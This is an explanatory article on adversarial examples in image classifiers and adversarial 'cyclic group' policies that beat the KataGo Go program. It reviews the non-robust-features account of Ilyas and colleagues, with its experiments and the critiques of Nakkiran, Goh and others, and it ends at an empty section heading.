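# Go exploits and the non-robust-features account of adversarial examples

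## What are adversarial examples in images, and what is a Go exploit?

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a trained machine-learning model commit an error that a person would not. The best-known examples are photographs. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, and a change too faint for the eye to notice can switch its output from the right category to an absurd one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found it in many kinds of models, including classifiers that match or beat people on standard tests.

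The board game Go has a case that looks related. KataGo, a free open-source Go program, plays far better than any human on even terms. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes computer opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games yet lose to amateurs. They win by steering KataGo into positions that it badly misjudges. This way of playing is called an adversarial policy. It makes one particular program, the victim, blunder, but would fail against almost anyone else.

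### The panda and the gibbon

The standard illustration of an image attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). They took a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The new picture looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

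The static is not random. A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, and for GoogLeNet the list has about 150,000 entries. Training adjusts the network's internal weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attack holds the weights still and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss. It works out, for each number in the picture, whether a small increase or a small decrease would make the output worse, and then moves every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

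x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true label, θ the weights and J the loss. In the panda example ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. No single pixel changes visibly, but all the changes push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up. If a unit in the network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the attack can shift that sum by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε.

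The perturbation set Δ(x) is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input x. For images, it usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than ε. An attack succeeds if some change δ in Δ(x) makes the model misclassify x + δ. An adversarial example must also be one that a person would not misclassify. Keeping ε small ensures this, because if every allowed change is invisible, an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so no one has to check each altered image.

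A perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do. The panda attack needs the network's weights because it uses them to calculate the harmful direction. Security researchers call this white-box access. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call gray-box access, which let it run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. They also assumed a fixed victim, one that does not learn from its defeats during the attack. Their threat model has no ε. The attacker may place stones or pass, like any other player, but may not edit the board or tamper with the program's inputs.

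### Stones, liberties and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines (361 intersections). Black moves first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured and removed. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few points (komi) to compensate for moving second.

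Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. Each empty point next to the group is a liberty. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, one move from capture. Most rule sets forbid a player to fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures enemy stones. The ko rule forbids certain immediate recaptures that would otherwise let the same position repeat forever.

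Under these rules, a group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it even by surrounding it completely. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can fill neither, because a stone in one eye has no liberties while the other eye remains open. Some eyes are false, meaning the opponent can threaten part of the surrounding wall and force the owner to fill the space. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, and real otherwise.

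Sometimes two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. Each side then fills the other's liberties one by one in a capturing race, which the group with more liberties usually wins. Counting liberties is tedious but simple, and club players do it routinely.

The Go exploit that matters most here turns on a cyclic group, one that forms a large closed ring around other stones. Drawn small, with X for the victim's stones, O for the adversary's and dots for empty points, the end of the story looks like this:

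```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O O . O .
```

The inner O group has two eyes and is alive. The ring of twenty X stones has no eyes, and its one remaining liberty is the gap in the bottom row. If O plays there, O captures the whole ring. Real rings are larger and more ragged, and they start with many more liberties, but a human player judges them by the same test as any other group. Enclosing a living group doesn't protect the ring, so it needs two eyes of its own, a way out, or some enemy stones that it can capture in time.

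According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website for the attack, the adversary first forms the inside group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimate of its own winning chances stays high even many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. According to the site, the method is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

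### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value head estimates how likely each player is to win. The network can play without search by picking a move that the policy head favours. Wang and colleagues rated the strongest network at the time, playing this way, at about the level of a top-100 European player, and elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as competitive with top professionals.

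In normal use KataGo adds a tree search, which does the job that players call reading: trying out continuations before committing to a move. The search starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible moves. In the form that DeepMind's program AlphaZero made standard, and that KataGo builds on, each step takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

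Q(s, a) is the average result so far of continuations that begin with move a in position s. P(s, a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have led to good results, but also moves that the policy head rates as probable and the search has hardly tried. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the new estimate into every position along the path. After a set number of these walks, called visits, or when time runs out, KataGo chooses its move largely by how often the search has tried each candidate.

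More visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. If the network misjudges a position but correctly judges the positions that can follow it, the search corrects the mistake by averaging in those later judgements. Averaging cannot remove an error that the network also makes in all the later positions.

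KataGo learns by self-play, without human games. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that the network plays better with search than alone, so the program plays many games against itself using search, and training then adjusts the network to predict that stronger play. The policy head learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head learns to predict who won. Each improved network makes the next round of searches better.

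Wu's additions to the AlphaZero recipe greatly reduced the computation this required. The original design used convolutional layers, in which each point receives information only from nearby points in the previous layer, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu added components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer. KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training but plays no direct part in choosing moves. Its inputs include some facts computed by hand-written code, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. Wu also rebalanced the training data, because a single game provides data on hundreds of moves but only one final result. Without this change, the value head learns more slowly than the policy head, and from noisier data.

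These exploits are surprising because a program trained by self-play faces an opponent that tries to beat it throughout training. Training should therefore expose easy exploits and remove them, and an idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. There was also reason to expect that playing strength in Go would be nearly transitive at high levels, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The exploits break this pattern because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues use this cycle to distinguish an exploit from stronger play, since an opponent that simply played better Go than KataGo would also beat the amateurs.

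### How strong KataGo is now

KataGo has become much stronger since those first attacks. Its public training run, which uses computing power donated by volunteers, began in November 2020 and has produced more than 106 million training games. According to KataGo's training site, the project released version 1.17.0 on 29 July 2026, the first official release to support transformer models. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models, and it lets each point on the board use information directly from every other point. The site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main run began switching its self-play to them in late August, and the network with the highest reliable rating is now a transformer. The developers suspect that a flaw in training is still limiting the transformers, so they will probably get stronger.

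Wu told Go Magic that, after training on extra examples, KataGo's newer networks correctly judge the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Changing the architecture did not solve it in an earlier experiment either. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic attack also worked on a transformer-based Go program trained for the study.

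In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul after receiving a two-stone handicap, which is worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). The match gives a rough measure of the gap between KataGo and the best human. Shin chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and he thought three would have given him the advantage (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

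The conditions also favoured the human. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Even so, it could search a reported 26,000 variations per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If a variation is roughly a visit, that is several times the budget at which Wang and colleagues already rated an older network far above any human. The result surprised people who follow the game. Before the match, KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and had won a fair number of games giving three or four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

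Shin apparently won without any exploit. He lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo upset a month of preparation. In the second, he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He later cut a large white group in two, won the resulting fight, and took the game by 4.5 points. In the third, he kept to quiet territorial play and won by 11.5 points. His play did not resemble the cyclic attack, and computer evaluations gave him at least a 95% chance of winning throughout the third game. Under the cyclic attack, the losing program's own evaluation still shows it winning after the game is already lost. Three games are a small sample, and Shin told The Korea Times that he could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently even with a two-stone head start. The best player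 alive, after months of study, needed that head start to win by good play, whereas Wang and colleagues report that human experts can use the cyclic attack to beat superhuman Go programs consistently without a computer's help.

GoogLeNet's gibbon and KataGo's ring are both cases where a capable program is confident and wrong about something that people judge without much trouble. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation for the errors on images. They argued that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label on ordinary pictures but that tiny changes can break or reverse. Does the same explanation hold for a ring of stones on a Go board, or do the two failures merely look alike?

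## What does the non-robust-features account claim, and what experiments support it?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial static, such as the static that turned the panda into a gibbon, carries information about the class it imitates. It does so by reversing non-robust features, the brittle but predictive patterns on which the classifier relies. Most earlier explanations treated adversarial examples as defects of the model or results of geometry, which implied that the static had nothing to do with gibbons. For instance, a network may have fitted chance patterns in a finite training set, or its input may consist of so many numbers that every picture lies close to some wrong answer.

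The argument starts from the fact that training rewards only correct labels. A tail and ears are good evidence of an animal, but training does not favour them over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) set limits on the claim in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to comments from other researchers. They accept that some attacks exploit plain bugs, the kind that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs". They also accept that the data may not be the only cause, since some architectures might never pick up the brittle patterns. But they argue that even if every bug were fixed, classifiers would still be vulnerable as long as they relied on useful features that a small change can flip.

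### The definitions

The formal definitions cover the simplest case, with two classes, where each input x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or add up pixel values in a way that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that features can be compared.

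A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. A feature that outputs only +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

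E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here inf means the lowest value the attacker can reach. For each input, the attacker picks the change from the perturbation set Δ(x) that harms this feature most, and the formula averages the resulting values.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Under attack, its average product with the label drops below zero, so it points to the wrong class.

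The perturbation set Δ(x) is part of this definition, so the same feature can be robust against one attacker and non-robust against another who is allowed to make larger changes. The formulas have no term for people, who matter only because they choose Δ(x).

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group at MIT, describes an artificial task that shows how a feature can be both very useful and very brittle. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

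Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.04. Any one of them picks the right class only 52% of the time, but their average has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time because the noise mostly cancels. The average is therefore much more accurate than the strong feature. An attacker who can change every number in the input by up to 0.08, which is small next to the noise, can move the average from +0.04 to −0.04 for one class and from −0.04 to +0.04 for the other. The average then has the wrong sign more than 99.99% of the time.

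For features like these, which are weighted sums of the input, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a short formula:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · s

where ε is the size of the allowed change and s measures how far the scaled feature can move per unit of change. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 and an s of 1, so an attack with ε = 0.08 leaves it at 0.82. The average of the weak features has a higher usefulness, 0.97, but its s is about 24, and the same attack takes it to −0.97.

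### Why ordinary training does not tell them apart

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total:

C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x))

Training picks the weights w_f and the constant b so as to lower a loss. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))]

When this expression is multiplied out, each feature appears only as w_f · E[y · f(x)], its weight times its usefulness, so robust usefulness does not affect it. Ordinary training therefore treats a brittle feature and a robust one alike if they are equally useful. In the artificial task, it favours the brittle average over the strong feature.

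Adversarial training lowers a different quantity:

E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y)]

At each step, adversarial training searches for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered input. A feature that the attacker can reverse adds to the loss, so training reduces the weight the model gives it.

How much this matters depends on the data, and in the artificial task the effect is large. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard type of linear classifier, trained in the ordinary way, gets more than 99% of unaltered inputs right but less than 1% of attacked ones. With adversarial training, the same classifier gets 95% right in both cases because it relies on the strong feature instead. They also proved that any classifier that gets 99% of unaltered inputs right on this task gets at most 19% of attacked ones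 right. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself.

### Removing the brittle patterns from the pictures

If the account is right about real photographs, ordinary training on pictures without brittle patterns should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The brittle patterns are unlabelled and invisible to people, so they can't be removed by hand. The researchers instead used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

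A network's answer is a weighted sum of the activations in its last internal layer, so these activations serve as the features in the definitions. For each training picture x, the researchers recorded the robust network's activations, g(x). They then picked a different training picture at random and altered it over 1,000 steps to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x). They gave the result, x_r, the label of x. It contains what the robust network uses to recognise x, while everything else comes from the random starting picture and has no connection with the label.

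They called the new collection a "robustified" dataset, trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested that network on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. In the results below, ε limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) instead of the change to any single value.

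| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered test pictures | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

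The network trained on robustified pictures was not exposed to attacks during training, yet it withstood about half of the smaller ones. The control network did slightly better on unaltered pictures but had almost no resistance to attacks, so rebuilding the pictures does not by itself produce robustness. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of optimisation, lowered the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which counts against the idea that the pictures merely encode the filter's weights.

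Robustness transfers only partially, since adversarial training itself reaches 82% accuracy against the smaller attacks. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between robustified and natural pictures. Under the smaller attack, a network trained on robustified pictures scored 62% on unseen robustified pictures but 48% on natural ones. Engstrom and colleagues still conclude that none of the usual suspected causes, such as a particular architecture or optimisation method, can be enough to cause the vulnerability regardless of the data, because all of them were present when the network came out fairly robust.

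### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The robustified dataset shows that robustness can come from the training data. It leaves open whether the brittle patterns are any use for recognising real pictures. For that, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as they could arrange it, nothing else was of use:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. Assign each training picture a target class t. In one version t is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, the next class in the list, so that all pictures of one class get the same new class.
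3. Alter the picture slightly, within ε, so that the classifier takes it for a member of class t.
4. Store the altered picture with t as its label.
5. Train a new classifier on the stored pictures and test it on original, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a picture, that would change each one by about two of the 256 possible brightness levels. A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog marked "cat".

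They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes of animals. The accuracies are for the original test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

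A person could learn nothing about dogs or cats from the randomly relabelled set, because what the pictures show has no relation to their labels. Yet the new classifier trained on it scored 63.3% on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would score 10%. The only useful information in its training pictures was the faint pattern that the attack had added, and learning that pattern helped it classify natural photographs. This would not have happened if the pattern exploited a flaw peculiar to the first classifier.

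The result is stranger under the fixed rule, because the visible content now consistently predicts the wrong label. A classifier that relied on that content would learn to call dogs "cat" and would get almost every test picture wrong. The new classifier labeled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. When the researchers shifted the test labels by the same rule, so that following the visible content would count as correct, it matched only 16.2% of them. It had therefore followed the invisible pattern more than twice as often as the visible content.

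The fixed rule also rules out an explanation that random labels leave open, that the classifier learned from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1). With random labels, the feature starts with no relation to the new label. The attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the target each time, which creates a weak correlation, so a classifier could learn a little from the robust feature. Under the fixed rule, a dog marked "cat" starts with a feature value of −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. The feature still strongly indicates a dog, so it can't account for the classifier's correct answers. The 43.7% score under the fixed rule is therefore stronger evidence than the higher score of 63.3% with random labels.

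The same reasoning addresses an oddity in the definitions. Goh showed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a brittle one that predicts nothing can formally count as useful and non-robust. If the classifiers had relied on such mixtures, training under the fixed rule would have taught them to associate the useful part with the wrong class, and their accuracy on real pictures would have fallen sharply.

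In another check, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier, instead of an ordinary one, to make the altered pictures. Small changes rarely alter such a classifier's output, so the pictures should acquire little brittle signal for their new labels. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of new classifiers trained on these pictures fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with the fixed rule. The fixed-rule classifier matched 65.5% of the shifted labels, so it had learned from the visible content.

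The restricted ImageNet figures need a little care because dogs account for 118 of the set's 203 original ImageNet categories, so a program that always answered "dog" might score around 58%. The relabelling gives a classifier no reason to do that, however, since random labels make all nine classes equally common and the fixed rule moves every dog picture to another class. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because its classes are equal in size. The CIFAR-10 classifiers also did well on a separately collected set of test pictures, scoring 55% with random labels and 44% with the fixed rule.

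In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images, including scans, X-rays and tissue slides, and got a similar result. Classifiers trained only on altered, relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. They reached 59.24% on one collection, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a two-class pneumonia test, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment used only random labels, so these figures are still subject to the loophole that the fixed rule closes.

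### A model with two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case in which they could calculate everything exactly. The data form two clouds of points with the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, one for each class. The clouds have opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same spread. The spread can be wide in some directions and narrow in others, and a matrix Σ describes it. The most accurate classifier is

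C(x) = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

The classifier weights each measurement by the distance of its average from zero, divided by its variance. A measurement that hardly varies within a class gets a large weight, because even a slight shift in it is good evidence. An attacker's budget ε limits ordinary straight-line distance, in which a step of 0.1 counts the same in every direction, regardless of variance. The classifier is vulnerable in directions where a step is short in straight-line distance but long relative to the variation within a class.

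Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They are equally informative. Either alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and together they give it 99.8% of the time. The best weights are 1 / 0.25 = 4 for the first and 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40 for the second, so a typical point of the positive class scores 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. To bring that score to zero, an attacker must move the first measurement by 2 or the second by only 0.2, which makes the second more brittle.

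An attacker who can move each point by a distance of 0.33 cuts the accuracy of this classifier from 99.8% to about 3%. Adversarial training leaves the estimated centres where they were but changes the estimated spread to

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is a spread of 1 in every direction, and λ falls as ε grows. The added term matters most where the true spread is small, so training in effect treats the second measurement as far noisier than it is. For an attacker with a budget of 0.33, 1/λ is about 0.1, and the weights become roughly 2.3 and 0.85. The resulting classifier is right on 98.1% of unaltered points and still on about 91% of attacked ones. It has given up a little accuracy by largely ignoring good evidence.

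In some such problems, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar arrangement of points that some classifiers can separate perfectly even under attack. Ordinary training on these points finds a perfectly accurate but vulnerable classifier, and only adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust.

### Predictions to test in other settings

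If non-robust features cause a model's failures, then the patterns an attacker adds to push the output towards a wrong answer should be ones that go with that answer in ordinary data. The relabelling experiments test this prediction. If the added patterns had no predictive value, the new classifiers would have done no better than chance or, under the fixed rule, would have learned to assign the wrong labels.

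On this account, attacks should also transfer from one model to another. Two networks trained separately on the same kind of data are likely to find the same useful patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one should reverse it for the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool one network, ResNet-50, and relabelled by the fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary classifier of that architecture. This correlation rests on only five architectures, but the account had led them to expect it. Engstrom and colleagues also cite attacks that Preetum Nakkiran, one of the commentators, designed not to transfer. New classifiers could learn nothing useful from them.

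The account also predicts that adversarial training should make a model stop using its brittle features, and that accuracy on ordinary inputs should drop where those features were useful. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83%, and Mouton and colleagues found losses of 2 to 12 percentage points on medical images. These are net figures, because brittle features sometimes mislead a model too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that a robust classifier got 4 to 5% of the unaltered pictures in the full ImageNet test right where its ordinary counterpart got them wrong.

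Accuracy figures do not show which features a network has dropped. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined this directly in a very small network that had to compress 100 input features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. Elimadi made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, so that a small change could swamp the weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 in all four settings tested, including two in which ordinary training kept every feature. However, the network reconstructs numbers instead of classifying pictures, and Elimadi decided in advance which features would be fragile.

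Finally, people should find the brittle features incomprehensible. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" follows for images because researchers choose a perturbation set, Δ(x), of changes too faint to affect what a person sees, so a person cannot be relying on any feature that such a change reverses. The inference would fail if the changes were visible.

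Maps of which pixels most affect a classifier's output fit the prediction. Tsipras and colleagues found that these maps match what people see in the picture much more closely when the classifier is robust. Mouton and colleagues found that, on a kidney scan, the map for a robust classifier concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while the map for an ordinary one looked almost like noise. But a pattern that looks like noise may still come from something people would recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many brittle features respond to small pieces of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

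## How well does the account hold up for images today?

The relabelling result has held up well. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, doubted it at first and then reproduced it independently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reproduced it again in 2026, with accuracies of 62.0% when the new labels were random and 33.4% when they followed a fixed rule. The dispute is over how much of image classifiers' vulnerability it explains.

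### Attacks that carry no usable signal

An ordinary attack lowers the network's loss for a target class t, and in doing so tends to add real evidence for t. Turning a dog into a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, for example, because planes usually appear against a blue background. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks without this side effect. He trained ten more networks on the same task and had the attack lower the sum

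L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others and y is the true label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. A pattern that all the networks treat as evidence for t would raise the second term, so the attack has to avoid it.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The last two columns give the accuracy on ordinary test pictures of a new classifier trained on the altered pictures, first against the true labels and then against labels shifted by the rule.

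| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each pixel value limited | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each pixel value limited | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, overall length limited | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, overall length limited | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

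Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A new classifier trained on the attack's images learned nothing useful about real photographs, and instead learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. He calls such attacks bugs and concludes that bugs are also abundant, although standard attacks find features.

The first row complicates the original account a little. Engstrom and colleagues had argued that new classifiers follow the brittle patterns more than the visible content, but here they followed the visible content more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. The preference seems to depend on the attack. Even so, a classifier that relied only on the visible content would have scored close to zero on the true labels.

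Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns. Every picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the pictures carry the wrong label. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from making the network memorise wrong labels.

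Engstrom and colleagues accept both results in their reply, because they claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable, not that these features are the only cause.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same values on every picture in the data but can flip when a picture changes slightly. This second function counts as useful and non-robust, so every data set, including the black and white squares, has non-robust features in the formal sense. Whether they matter depends on which functions a network tends to learn, which the definition doesn't cover. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a more precise framework is still needed, and rely on the experiments as evidence.

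### Leaked features and copied networks

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the relabelling result could come from robust features, a possibility that random labels leave open. Goh trained a linear model on the relabelled pictures using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. All ten stay useful under changes of length up to 0.25.

With random labels, the model scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing scores 10%. This is a lower bound on leakage, because more complex robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so leakage could account for a larger share. Under the fixed rule, the model scored 6.81%, below chance, so robust features lowered accuracy there. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule accuracy,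 as the 2019 account holds.

Another commentator, Eric Wallace, showed that a new network can also learn from a first network's ordinary mistakes, or from the labels it gives to pictures from an unrelated collection. This suggests that the relabelled pictures might let one network copy another. Engstrom and colleagues answer that their account describes the copying of useful features. They add that Nakkiran's altered pictures match the first network's answers just as well, yet a classifier trained on them does not recover that network's behaviour, so agreement with the first network's labels is not enough to explain the result.

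### Useful for which task?

The 2019 definition calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether such features help a network that learns in some other way. They built robust and non-robust versions of two image collections by the same matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used for the robustified pictures and their control. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that need none:

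- contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of one picture alike
- masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise

They trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activations to test what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original pictures, and took the worst result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust pictures still scored 0.645 under ordinary training. The robust and non-robust pictures both came from classifiers trained with labels, so that shared origin can't explain the gap.

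Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits the account without refuting it, since the 2019 claim concerns classifiers trained on labels, and non-robust features do predict the label for them. But the prediction about transfer needs the added condition that the two models share a training objective as well as similar data.

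The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on image quality staying the same. When Mouton and colleagues tested medical classifiers on images with added noise, blur or compression, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on one dataset and from 27.72% to 60.90% on another. It had lowered accuracy on clean images from both datasets.

Brittle patterns also don't always have the same effect when an attacker moves them from one picture to another. Zhang and colleagues studied unaltered pictures that an ordinary classifier got wrong and a robust one got right. Removing the finest detail corrected 31.8% of the ordinary classifier's errors. But when they added that detail to other pictures, the classifier gave those pictures the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The effect depended on how the detail lined up with the rest of the picture.

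Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on robustified images makes networks robust. Networks trained on these images showed limited robustness under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and accuracy under attack fell to 0.23% when the training used contrastive learning. They took this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Later work on separating bugs from features offers a different explanation.

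### How many attacks are bugs?

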